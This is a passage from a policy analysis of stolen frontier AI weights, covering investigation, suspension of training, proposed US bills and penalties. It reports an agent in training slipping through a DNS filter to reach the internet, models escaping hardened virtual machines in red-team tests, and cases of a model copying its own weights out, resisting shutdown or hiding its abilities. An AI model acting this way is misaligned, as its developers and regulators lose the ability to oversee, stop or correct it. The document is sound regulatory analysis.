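Most of the related models in these experiments were fine-tuned versions of the originals, so the detection rates already allow for ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning does more damage to planted fingerprints, which a developer creates by training the model to give a peculiar answer to a secret question. In *KinGuard* (2026), a short round of fine-tuning erased one planted fingerprint and made another unreliable. In *DNF* (2026), fine-tuning reduced one fingerprint's success rate to 0 per cent but left another's at 100 per cent. A developer that wants to plant a fingerprint should test it against fine-tuning first, and should not rely on it alone.

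A stolen model is harder to identify when the thief tries to hide its origin. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, defeated ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful. Zhang and colleagues assumed the holder would not try to evade the test, and their largest model had 14 billion weights, about a seventieth of the trillion in the running example.

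Even a low rate of false matches matters if the licensing body checks many models. Suppose it questions 1,000 services, one of which runs the stolen model, using a test with Stemma's error rates. It should expect about ten false matches, so any one match would have only about an 8 per cent chance of being correct. A match would therefore justify asking for the suspect's weights, or a court order to seize them, but not an accusation. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn against using their scores as the sole basis for enforcement.

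Fingerprinting is most likely to catch a criminal who sells access to a stolen model. If an intelligence service runs the model only in its own data centre, outsiders can't query it, so years without a match would be poor evidence that no theft took place.

### Who should investigate

The developer has to start the investigation, because nobody else knows its systems or can act within minutes. But it has strong reasons to find as little as possible. A hired forensic firm usually has more experience with intrusions, but the developer pays it and controls what it sees. A licensing body is more independent than either, although a new one would have few staff able to do the work.

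It seems best to divide the investigation among the developer, a forensic firm and the licensing body. The developer would contain the intrusion and preserve the evidence. The forensic firm, which the licensing body had approved and the developer had hired before receiving its licence, would reconstruct what happened and report to both. The licensing body could inspect all the evidence, and it alone would decide when to close the case. It could appoint a separate review panel for the worst cases, but the Microsoft review took about seven months, so a panel would be too slow for urgent decisions such as whether to stop training.

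A licence should also cover the possibility that a model took the weights. Developers use their own models for much of their engineering work, so a security team might ask one to search the logs. If a model may have copied itself out, neither it nor a closely related model should take part in the investigation.

Microsoft cooperated fully with the Board, but a licensing body can't assume that every developer will. The AI Incident Reporting Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill with the widest reporting trigger, would let the Commerce Secretary inspect records and issue subpoenas, but these powers exist to enforce the duty to report. The Secretary could use them to find out whether a developer had reported a theft properly, but perhaps not to investigate fully how the theft happened. A licence would need to grant that investigative power separately.

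American companies often have their lawyers hire the forensic firm so they can claim legal privilege over its report and keep it out of court. Privilege generally protects communications between client and lawyer, and a server log does not become privileged because a lawyer has read it. A licence could therefore require a factual report that covers the route the thieves took, the models they could reach, the evidence and its gaps. The lawyers could give their advice about liability in a separate document, which the licensing body would have no right to see.

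Developers will object that once they give a regulator the factual report, people who are suing them can demand it too. The House bill answers part of this objection, because under it a developer does not waive privilege or trade secret protection by submitting information. A licence could adopt the same rule. The licensing body should also be able to examine the raw evidence, as the Defense Department can, so that it does not have to rely on the developer's account.

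### When to close a case

For each of its 46 hypotheses, Microsoft asked a team to prove how the theft had occurred, that it could no longer happen the same way, and that Microsoft would detect it if it did. This is a good standard for closing a case, but a developer may never be able to prove how the theft occurred. If it can't, it should have to close every plausible route. An outside tester could then try those routes and check that the attempts set off alarms.

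The licensing body would also have to record a finding about the weights themselves:

| Finding | Typical evidence | What the licensing body does |
|---|---|---|
| Theft excluded | Complete logs that the intruder could not alter show that nobody read the files, or that too little data left to hold a usable copy | Withdraws its warnings |
| Theft neither shown nor excluded | The intruder could have read the weights, and the logs are missing or inconclusive | Acts as if a copy exists, and looks at the case again every six months |
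| Theft probable | Somebody read the files, and a transfer of a matching size followed | Does the same, and searches actively for the model |
| Theft confirmed | Police recover a copy, or a suspect model's weights match | Tries to get the copy taken down, and warns everyone it could endanger |

The second finding will probably be common. If the licensing body treated it as good news, a developer with poor logs would do better than one with complete logs that revealed a theft. The licensing body can remove that advantage by acting as if a copy exists. Doing so need not imply that the developer was careless, which is a question to consider when setting penalties.

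This rule could be harsh on a developer whose intruder had a useful password for a day and apparently did nothing with it. But a developer with good records can often rule out a theft over the network without knowing what the intruder did. If the smallest usable copy of the model is 500 gigabytes and only 3 gigabytes of unexplained data left the network during the whole intrusion, the intruder could not have taken a usable copy that way. The developer would still have to rule out a copy carried out on a disk, which is easier if the intruder never entered the building.

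An unresolved case shouldn't stay open forever. The best models that anyone can download are only months behind the leading ones, and once they match the stolen model's dangerous abilities, the stolen copy adds little to what criminals can already get. The licensing body could then end the special warnings and searches. It should still keep the evidence, since a later discovery might reveal who the intruder was and what else they took.

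## When to suspend training

A developer whose model has been stolen is probably already training the next one, which will usually be more capable. If the intruder can still get into the developer's systems, they may steal that one too. The licensing body could suspend training, but every idle day is expensive, and a suspension does nothing about the copy already stolen. Whether to suspend therefore depends mostly on what else could still be stolen.

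### Three reasons to stop

The strongest reason to suspend training is that an intruder may still have access to the developer's systems. During training, a developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished weights that let it resume after a crash. The intruder could steal any checkpoint, and later ones are usually more capable. Stopping the run prevents new checkpoints, but the intruder can still take the old ones unless the developer also moves them to storage with no network connection.

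Training can also destroy evidence. Developers delete old checkpoints to save space, and busy machines overwrite their own logs and memory. This justifies stopping the machines that the intruder may have touched, but not a separate data centre. The affected machines need to stay stopped only until investigators have copied their data, which should take a few days at most.

The theft may also show that the security plan was inadequate. The licensing body allowed the training because the plan was supposed to resist certain attackers. If one of them got through, that reason no longer holds, even if the intruder has left and the evidence is safe. But the danger is less immediate in that case, so the licensing body could let some work continue while the developer repairs the plan.

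| Activity | Intruder may still be inside | Evidence is at risk | Security plan was inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Stop it on every network the intruder could reach | Stop it on the affected machines until investigators have copied them | Start no new large runs; continue existing ones only with extra protection |
| Stored checkpoints | Move them offline | Delete nothing | Store them under the revised plan |
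| Internal use | Stop any use that can reach the weight store | Stop it on the affected machines | Limit it to fewer staff and tools |
| Public service | Usually continue, on separate machines | Continue on unaffected machines | Continue unless the service has the same flaw |

The case for suspension is usually weakest for the service that offers the model to the public. If the thief already has the model that customers use, taking the service offline protects very little, and some customers may be using the model to fix software that the thief will attack. The exceptions are when the intruder may have altered the model and when the service's servers also give access to newer weights.

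If a model copied its own weights out of the developer's systems, the developer should first stop all internal use of that model, because the model itself caused the breach. The developer can keep using other models that are not closely related to it.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work at least three times in 2026. These pauses show that a developer can stop specific parts of its work while continuing the rest, although no government ordered them and none followed a known theft of weights.

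The narrowest pause affected a single model trained for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using the model internally saw kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July led to a broader pause. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided case by case which work could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning (in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was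 still on hold on August 18.

The new safeguards soon failed. On September 20, an agent in training found a gap in the filter on DNS, the internet's address book, and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the agent should have had access only to a stored copy of the web. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause ended on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

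A power to suspend training is of little use if the developer can't reliably stop a run. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for about two and a half hours. At one gigabit per second, that is long enough to send out the entire one-terabyte file in the running example.

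OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no dollar figure. It estimated that monitoring alone added roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used to run the monitored models. To get better figures, a licensing body could require each developer to estimate in its security plan what stopping each large run for a day would cost, before anyone has a reason to exaggerate.

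### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill with the 72-hour reporting duty, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model. The Secretary would have to find that the activity presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure would work as follows:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
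2. The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once and lasts up to 45 days. It must state what the developer has to stop, by when, and the criteria for lifting it. If the developer could remove the risk by some corrective action, the order must describe that too.
3. The developer has 10 days to apply for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the application, has to disclose the information behind the order, and bears the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports it.
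4. The Secretary may then issue a final order with a full written finding. It lasts up to 90 days.
5. The Secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, with no limit on the number of renewals, but needs a new finding each time based on the facts at that point.

The developer can ask the Secretary at any time to lift the order, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer. The Secretary must lift it if the developer has met the stated criteria or if the activity would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk.

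If the Secretary serves a provisional order on day 0 and the developer applies for a hearing on day 10, the decision could come as late as day 40. The Secretary would then have five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses on day 45. If the Secretary misses that deadline, a second provisional order would require materially different facts. A final order issued on day 45 could run until day 135 without renewal.

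For the first 45 days, the developer can challenge the order in court only on constitutional grounds. Once the order is final, the developer can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days. The order stays in force during the case unless the court decides otherwise, and the court can overturn it only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Judges usually defer to the government under this test. At $20 million a day, a developer could lose $900 million before a judge considered whether the Secretary had the facts right.

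The order can be limited to particular people, purposes or means of access, and its terms can depend on whether certain safeguards are in place. The Secretary could, for example, forbid training only on machines with an outside connection. This flexibility would be important after a theft, because one network may be compromised while another is clean.

### Would a theft be enough?

A theft alone would probably not justify an emergency order. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's activities will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

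- give help with a biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The Secretary can act only if the developer's own training, deployment or internal use presents such a risk. A thief could well create one by using a stolen model to build a cyber weapon, but that would not meet this condition.

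The case for suspending training is stronger if the intruder still has access, because further training would give the thief a better model and so arguably contribute to a catastrophe. The Secretary would need evidence that the intruder still has access and that the new model could help cause a catastrophe of the required size. The catastrophe would also have to be "present or impending", which is hard to argue if the new model needs four more months of training.

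The definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's "storage", but the power to issue orders does not include it. The Secretary therefore can't directly order the developer to move its checkpoints offline, although that may be the most urgent measure. An order could perhaps get the same result indirectly by suspending all training until the developer had moved them, but adding "storage" to the power would be simpler.

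An inadequate security plan is not a ground for an emergency order, and neither is the need to preserve evidence. After an incident, the Under Secretary could order a new assessment of safeguards at the largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. This procedure would not apply to a smaller developer with equally poor security.

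The bill could obstruct a later licensing regime. It would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to limit a developer's work because of imminent catastrophic risk. A licensing law would have to refer expressly to that provision or base its suspensions on another ground. An unrepaired breach of the security plan would be a good ground, because it is much easier to prove than an impending disaster.

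### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on July 23, days after OpenAI confirmed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill has not become law. In August, Lieu called on Congress to pass it before the end of the year (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

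The Secretary could act only after a "covered incident". These incidents include a model interfering with its own shutdown, hiding its abilities from monitoring, or doing something unintended that kills at least 10 people or costs at least $100 million. They also include loss of control, for instance when a model gains unauthorised access to its own weights. The definition would therefore cover a model that exfiltrates itself but not theft by a human outsider.

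The bill might not cover even some self-exfiltration, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* presents the Hugging Face attack as the reason for the bill, and that attack began during a structured test. The bill should therefore make clear whether the exclusion would apply to it.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
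|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Ground | The developer's work presents an imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident has occurred |
| Theft by an outsider | Probably not enough alone | Not covered |
| What the order can stop | Development, deployment and internal use | Answers, user access or the whole system; the bill does not mention training |
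| Duration | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | No stated limit |
| First appeal | Hearing, with a decision within 30 days | Petition within 48 hours, with a decision within 5 days |
| Court review | After a final order | On a petition within 60 days of the order |
| Maximum fine for disobeying | $10 million per violation, each day counting separately | $20 million a day |

The Kill Switch Act has better rules on evidence. A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the records of what the system was doing. The Secretary would then have to verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or some other forensic check. A licence could apply the same duties to every suspension.

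Its appeal is also faster, but a petition fails if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. That rule would let a busy department reject a sound objection by ignoring it. The lack of a time limit on shutdown orders is worse, because an order could in principle last until a court lifted it or the department dropped it.

### Working out whether to suspend

A licensing body needs some way to compare the danger of continuing with the cost of stopping. A simple rule is to suspend training if

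*p* × *L* > *c* × *d*

where *p* is the chance that the intruder still has access, *L* is the added loss if they take the next model, *c* is the cost of one day's delay and *d* is the number of days. The loss includes harm to other people as well as to the developer.

Suppose the added loss would be $5 billion and a 14-day suspension would cost $20 million a day. The delay costs 14 × $20 million = $280 million, so the break-even chance is 280 / 5,000 = 5.6 per cent. The figures are only illustrative, and the result changes a lot with them:

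| Added loss | Days | Cost per day | Break-even chance of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 14 | $20 million | 5.6% |
| $1 billion | 14 | $20 million | 28% |
| $20 billion | 14 | $20 million | 1.4% |
| $5 billion | 14 | $5 million | 1.4% |
| $5 billion | 3 | $20 million | 1.2% |
| $5 billion | 45 | $20 million | 18% |
| $5 billion | 135 | $20 million | 54% |

If there is about a 10 per cent chance that the thieves still have access, whether to suspend training for two weeks depends on how dangerous the next model would be. Nobody can estimate this precisely, so the licensing body would have to rely on the developer's tests of earlier checkpoints and assume the next model would be at least as capable as the stolen one.

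The rule also shows why the developer shouldn't make this decision alone. If most of the harm would fall on other people and the developer expected to lose only $300 million itself, it would keep training until the chance of continued access reached 93 per cent.

#### What the simple rule leaves out

The rule assumes that an intruder with access will take the model during those 14 days, but a patient one might wait for the run to finish. If an intruder with access had a 5 per cent chance of taking the model each day, the chance over two weeks would be about 51 per cent, and the break-even chance of access would rise from 5.6 to about 11 per cent.

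It also assumes that a suspension protects the whole model. If the intruder can still reach the old checkpoints, stopping the run protects only the progress the model would have made in the next 14 days. If that progress accounts for $500 million of the $5 billion, the break-even chance is 56 per cent, and the suspension is probably a waste of money. Once the developer moves the checkpoints offline, the suspension protects everything and the break-even chance falls back to 5.6 per cent. So an order to stop training should nearly always come with an order to move the checkpoints offline.

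Pausing training for 12 hours costs $10 million at $20 million a day, which is worth paying if there is even a 0.2 per cent chance that the intruder could take the next model. OpenAI already does something similar for its own models. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a high-priority alert is false. A licence could require the same when an alarm suggests that an intruder is inside the weight store, without waiting for the licensing body's approval.

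The licensing body should also repeat the calculation as evidence arrives, ignoring money already lost to the delay and considering only whether one more day is worth $20 million. If continued access would create a 5 per cent daily chance of a theft costing $5 billion, each extra day is worthwhile as long as the chance of continued access is above 8 per cent.

In the running example, the developer files its first full report on Friday. It has closed the stolen account, but the intruder had time to create others. Suppose the forensic firm puts the chance of continued access at 20 per cent. The licensing body should then suspend training on the research network and require the developer to move the checkpoints offline. If, ten days later, the firm has found no other way in and lowers its estimate to 4 per cent, this reason for the suspension no longer applies. A developer that could move the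 run to a clean, isolated network on Sunday could restart training that day.

These estimates will be rough, and a forensic firm may not want to give a number. But letting the run continue without an estimate is still a decision about the risk.

### When training can restart

OpenAI's experience suggests that a developer should not restart training as soon as it has fixed the known flaw. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that the upgrades after the Hugging Face attack proved insufficient. In September the company set two conditions for restarting, checking that it had closed the DNS gap and testing the system further by attacking it.

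The additional tests were worthwhile because closing the DNS gap alone would have left other weaknesses open. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own defences. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines (computers simulated in software to isolate a program), new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate.

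The licensing body should state the conditions for restarting in the suspension order itself, as the FRONTIER Act requires. For a theft by an outsider, they could be:

- The developer has closed every known route into the weight store and replaced every password and key that the intruder could have read.
- The forensic firm has found no sign of the intruder for a set period, using logs that the intruder could not have altered.
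- Investigators have copied the evidence they need.
- An outside tester has tried the original route and similar ones, and each attempt either failed or set off an alarm in time to stop a theft.
- The developer has shown that it can stop the run within minutes, including when the automatic system fails.
- The licensing body has approved changes to the security plan.

OpenAI reported in November that a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A developer should demonstrate this ability to an inspector with the usual shutdown disabled, because the September run continued for hours after its automatic shutdown failed.

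Training can restart if the intruder has gone and the new defences work, even though a stolen copy may exist. The conditions for restarting should not include proof that nobody stole the weights, because many investigations will never settle that question and prolonging the suspension would not help to answer it.

Work could restart in stages. When OpenAI moved work to its new environments in August, it gave priority to safety research and tested its safeguards on smaller runs before attempting the largest. A licensing body could approve work in a similar order, starting with work that needs no access to the weight store. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that a developer should need structured safety documentation before it continues *any* frontier reinforcement learning run. A developer that had already prepared such documents for its licence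 could revise them after a theft.

The licensing body also has to respond quickly. The FRONTIER Act allows 14 days to answer an application, which at $20 million a day would cost the developer another $280 million, as much as the whole suspension in the earlier calculation. Three working days seems more reasonable if the forensic firm has been reporting to the licensing body throughout. If the licensing body misses that deadline, the suspension should lapse unless a senior official renews it with written reasons. This creates some risk of a premature restart, but without the rule the licensing body could prolong a suspension by not answering, and sometimes would.

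### Helping rivals and discouraging reports

A suspension could let competitors catch up. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that Donald Trump made a version of this argument in September, saying critics wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". Domestic rivals might also keep training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic considered its own guardrails enough to prevent the behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

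The argument against suspending training is weak when the suspension is short and an intruder is still inside the network. A 14-day suspension would shorten a six-month lead by about 8 per cent, whereas a thief who takes the next model could erase the lead completely. If the thief works for a rival, any further training on the compromised network also benefits that rival.

This argument is much stronger against a long suspension. A provisional order followed by a final one could suspend training for 135 days, three-quarters of a six-month lead. If the intruder has gone and only the security plan needs work, the developer loses that time without protecting the next model from any known intruder. In that case, the licensing body should restrict the riskiest work and let the rest continue under temporary safeguards.

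The thief could also use the stolen model while the developer's copy sits idle, so the suspension should exempt defensive work, such as the search for software flaws suggested earlier. The developer could do this work on isolated machines using the model the thief already has, so another theft of the same weights would add little harm.

A harder objection to answer is that suspension could discourage reporting. If a report is likely to lead to a $280 million delay, a developer has a strong reason to keep quiet. If it thinks the authorities have a 20 per cent chance of discovering the theft themselves, a fine would have to exceed $1.4 billion before hiding the theft became more expensive than reporting it. This ignores the cost of any suspension that followed discovery. The FRONTIER Act's fine for late reporting, $1 million a day, would take nearly four years to reach that amount.

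Making suspensions cheaper would help more than any plausible fine. If the developer could isolate the affected network and restart elsewhere after two days, the delay would cost $40 million and the necessary fine would fall to $200 million. If the internet provider's count of outgoing data also raised the chance of detection to 50 per cent, the necessary fine would fall to $80 million.

The licence should also state that suspension depends on the danger, not on who reported it. A developer that reports promptly and pauses its own training should have the paused days counted towards any suspension, and should be able to propose a narrower restriction before the licensing body imposes one. If a developer conceals an intrusion, it should face a longer suspension once the authorities find out, because they can no longer trust its account of whether the intruder has gone.

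## Whether to penalise a developer robbed by a state

A penalty blames the developer, whereas a suspension of training blames no one because it depends only on what else the thief could take. A penalty can seem unfair after a theft by a foreign intelligence service, because the developer is the victim of a crime and some of RAND's experts thought no defence could seriously hinder the most capable states. But much of the danger from a stolen model falls on people who had no say in how the developer guarded it.

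### Four rules

The licensing body could penalise every theft, only breaches of the security plan, only concealment, or nothing at all. Here is how four developers would fare:

| Developer | Penalise every theft | Penalise breaches of the plan | Penalise concealment | Penalise nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the plan, lost the weights, reported it | Pays | Pays nothing | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |
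| Broke the plan, lost the weights, reported it | Pays | Pays | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |
| Followed the plan, lost the weights, hid it | Pays if caught | Pays nothing | Pays if caught | Pays nothing |
| Broke the plan, but nobody stole anything | Pays nothing | Pays if an inspector notices | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |

Penalising every theft makes the developer treat harm to other people as its own cost. If it has a 4 per cent chance each year of losing a model to a foreign state, and the loss would do $5 billion of harm, the expected harm is $200 million a year. A developer that had to pay for this would buy every protection that prevented more harm than it cost, including ones that nobody had thought to put in the plan. It might also decide not to train a model it couldn't protect. The licensing body wouldn't have to prove carelessness, which helps when nobody learns how the thief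 got in, as with Microsoft's signing key. However, this rule is hardest on developers that look for thefts, because a developer that never looks won't find any and will usually pay nothing.

The main argument for penalising a developer only when it breaches its plan is that it can control whether it follows the plan, but not who attacks it. An inspector can also find a breach of the plan before any weights are stolen, and nobody has to establish whether the weights were taken. Existing law is closest to this rule. California can fine a large developer for departing from its published framework. The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill with the 72-hour deadline, would require large developers to comply with frameworks that meet federal minimum requirements. The rule's weakness is that the plan may be poor, and a developer that only wants to avoid fines will do no more than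 the plan lists.

A duty of care is a vaguer fault standard, under which the company must take reasonable precautions and a court decides afterwards what was reasonable. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted such a duty for AI companies in September. It could cover carelessness that no plan addressed. But after a theft, almost any gap the thief used looks like one a reasonable company would have closed. An approved plan sets the standard beforehand, which is fairer and probably easier to enforce.

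If the licensing body penalises only concealment, even a developer with terrible security can report a theft without being fined. The rule punishes the developer for its own choice rather than the thief's, and concealment leaves other people less time to protect themselves. This is probably the best rule for getting reports, but it does nothing to improve security.

The main argument against any penalties is that they discourage candour. Engineers who expect a fine will talk to investigators through lawyers, and the licensing body needs their account of the break-in more than the money. A government arguably also shares the blame if foreign spies can rob companies on its territory. But without penalties, a developer could ignore its plan or hide a theft without being punished, and few people would accept that from the operator of a nuclear plant.

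It seems best to penalise breaches of the plan and to penalise concealment much more heavily. But a developer that expects a fine for poor security has one more reason to keep quiet about a theft.

### The price of silence

As with suspensions, a developer that cares only about money will report a theft only if the fine for hiding it exceeds the cost of reporting divided by the chance of discovery. If reporting costs $200 million, mostly through suspended training and lost business, and the authorities have a 20 per cent chance of finding out, the fine must exceed $1 billion.

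Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, use a slightly different condition that seems more realistic. In their model, a company that hides a breach and gets caught bears the costs of disclosure as well as the fine. If *R* is the cost of reporting, *p* the chance of discovery and *F* the fine, the company reports when

*R* < *p* × (*R* + *F*), which means *F* > *R* × (1 − *p*) / *p*

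The necessary fine in the example falls to 200 × 0.8 / 0.2 = $800 million. It depends heavily on the chance of discovery. The last two columns show how long a developer would have to hide the theft before fines at the daily rates in the two House bills reached that amount:

| Chance of discovery | Fine needed | Days at $1 million (FRONTIER Act) | Days at $2 million (AI Incident Reporting Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
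| 5% | $3.8 billion | 3,800 | 1,900 |
| 10% | $1.8 billion | 1,800 | 900 |
| 20% | $800 million | 800 | 400 |
| 50% | $200 million | 200 | 100 |
| 80% | $50 million | 50 | 25 |

So neither bill would make a purely selfish developer report unless the authorities were fairly likely to catch it or it expected to hide the theft for years. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far weaker. Even if the state required a report and treated the failure to make one as a single violation, reporting would pay only if the chance of discovery exceeded 200 / 201, or 99.5 per cent. Under the EU's stronger maximum, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. If reporting cost it €200 million, a 25 per cent chance of discovery would be enough to make reporting pay.

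Many real companies would report a theft without making this calculation, because the law requires it or because their staff would be appalled if they didn't. The calculation matters most for a developer already in trouble, perhaps because it is short of money or about to sell shares.

#### When a developer has second thoughts

Daily fines for late reporting can discourage a developer that has missed the deadline from reporting at all. Suppose a hidden theft has a 50 per cent chance of being discovered, and any discovery would come a year after the deadline. Under the FRONTIER Act, hiding the theft has an expected cost of 0.5 × (200 + 365), or about $283 million, so reporting on time is cheaper at $200 million. But suppose the executives panic and say nothing, and 100 days after the deadline a new chief executive wants to report the theft. Reporting would now cost $300 million, including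 $100 million in fines for lateness, while continuing to hide the theft would still cost about $283 million on average.

The usual answer is to fine people less if they report themselves. The best-known economic analysis, Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), concerns harmful acts of the kind that environmental and safety rules cover. If a polluter faces a $1 million fine and a 20 per cent chance of getting caught, the authority can offer a fine just under $200,000 for self-reporting, and polluting remains about as unattractive as before. Kaplow and Shavell identified two gains from this. The authority needn't spend money detecting people who come forward, and those people face a certain sanction instead of an uncertain one.

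A licence could use this approach for late reports. A developer that came forward before any investigation began might pay a tenth of the daily fine, which in the example would reduce the cost of reporting on day 100 to $210 million. The discount should shrink with time, or developers would wait to see whether anybody noticed.

The idea is harder to apply to a fine for poor security. Reporting a theft already costs the developer $200 million before any fine. Suppose the developer would have to pay the security fine whether it reported the theft or was caught concealing it. If a concealed theft has a 20 per cent chance of being discovered, each dollar of the security fine requires four more dollars on the fine for concealment. A security fine of $50 million would raise the necessary concealment fine from $800 million to $1 billion. This is a good reason to keep fines low for developers that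 report, and to find some other way of making them follow their plans.

#### Hiding a theft and missing one

In the model, the regulator inspects companies at random and finds every breach, but it can't tell whether a company hid a breach or never noticed it, so the fine is the same either way. Laube and Böhme assume that companies miss 20 per cent of their breaches, which they consider optimistic. Companies targeted by a patient intelligence service probably miss more.

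With a fine of $800 million and a 20 per cent chance of discovery, a developer that honestly missed a theft would face an expected cost of 0.2 × ($200 million + $800 million) = $200 million. That encourages developers to invest in detection, but it also punishes some of them for missing an operation that a foreign government designed to go undetected.

A licence could penalise ignorance of a theft only where the developer had neglected the monitoring in its security plan, and impose the concealment fine only where the authorities can prove that the developer knew. But if they discover 20 per cent of hidden thefts and can prove knowledge in only half of those, the necessary fine doubles to $1.6 billion. To make knowledge easier to prove, the developer's alarm system should record who saw each alert and who dismissed it, in a log that staff can't alter.

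In Laube and Böhme's model of mandatory reporting, no company reports a breach without inspections if disclosure costs it anything. With inspections, the law reduces total costs only when a breach at one company easily endangers others, disclosure is cheap, companies notice most breaches and the authority is good at passing on useful warnings. A long suspension would make disclosure too expensive for a frontier developer to meet these conditions. However, Laube and Böhme leave out harm to individuals, so they probably understate the value of a warning about a stolen model.

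### Who might tell the authorities

The chance of discovery isn't fixed. If 30 employees know about a theft and each has a 2 per cent chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45 per cent. Together with a 20 per cent chance of discovery by other means, that makes about 56 per cent, and the necessary fine falls from $800 million to about $155 million. (This treats the employees as independent, which they aren't, since colleagues tend to talk each other into or out of things.)

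A developer could respond by telling fewer people. If only five knew, the chance of discovery would be about 28 per cent and the fine would need to be about $520 million. But five people could hardly investigate a theft across a large research network, and the engineers who first noticed the odd transfer would already know.

Protecting whistleblowers is therefore much cheaper than raising fines. The FRONTIER Act would set up a confidential channel for any member of the public to report a critical safety incident. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. A licence should require a prompt review of any report from a developer's own staff and forbid employment contracts that prevent such reports. The licensing body could also pay informants a share of the fine, as the SEC does for securities fraud.

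An intelligence agency watching a foreign laboratory might see the stolen model running there before the developer knows about the theft. The agency may then refuse to let anyone use the evidence in a penalty hearing, because that would reveal how it was obtained. A developer that understands this might worry that spies will discover the theft without worrying about a fine.

A formal warning would partly solve the problem. The agency would tell the developer, through the licensing body, that somebody appears to have its weights. The reporting deadline would run from that date, and the developer could no longer claim ignorance. If the developer stayed silent, the licensing body could prove concealment with a copy of the warning and its delivery date, without revealing the agency's source. But the agency might not be willing to warn the developer while it was still learning something useful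 from the thief.

### Why the nuclear exemption fits badly

Nuclear regulation divides defence between the company and the state. The regulator sets a design basis threat, which is the strongest attacker that a licensee must be able to resist, for example a group of trained and armed saboteurs with an accomplice on the staff. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission bases its security requirements on its own assessment of what attackers could do to a plant and the consequences.

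The company does not have to defend against more than that threat. The NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967) exempts a company that applies to build and run a reactor from having to design it to withstand attack or sabotage by an enemy of the country, "whether a foreign government or other person". A newer part of the nuclear regulations has the same exemption, under the title *Attacks and destructive acts*.

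This arrangement makes sense for reactors. An air strike on one would be an act of war, everybody would see it, and the victim's armed forces exist to deter such attacks. No electricity company could defend itself against an air force at a price its customers would pay.

State theft of model weights, by contrast, is espionage, which governments routinely carry out against each other without going to war, and the victim may not notice it. The wording of the nuclear rule is also a poor fit, because copying a file is not a destructive act and a major trading partner is not obviously an "enemy" in peacetime.

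A licence that exempted every theft by a foreign government would leave out the most likely thieves and require developers to protect their weights only against criminals and insiders. Intelligence services also don't always use sophisticated methods. If a server lacks multifactor authentication, a spy will use a stolen password and save an undisclosed software flaw for a harder target. A developer robbed by a state may therefore have had very bad security.

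The licence can still use a design basis threat, provided the licensing body defines the attacker by ability rather than by employer, as RAND's scale already does. The licensing body could set the threat at OC4, so that a developer must resist a foreign agency's routine operations but not its few top-priority ones, which belong to OC5. That would still be a demanding standard. Some developers would follow an approved plan and still have their weights stolen by an OC4 attacker, in which case the fault would lie with the plan.

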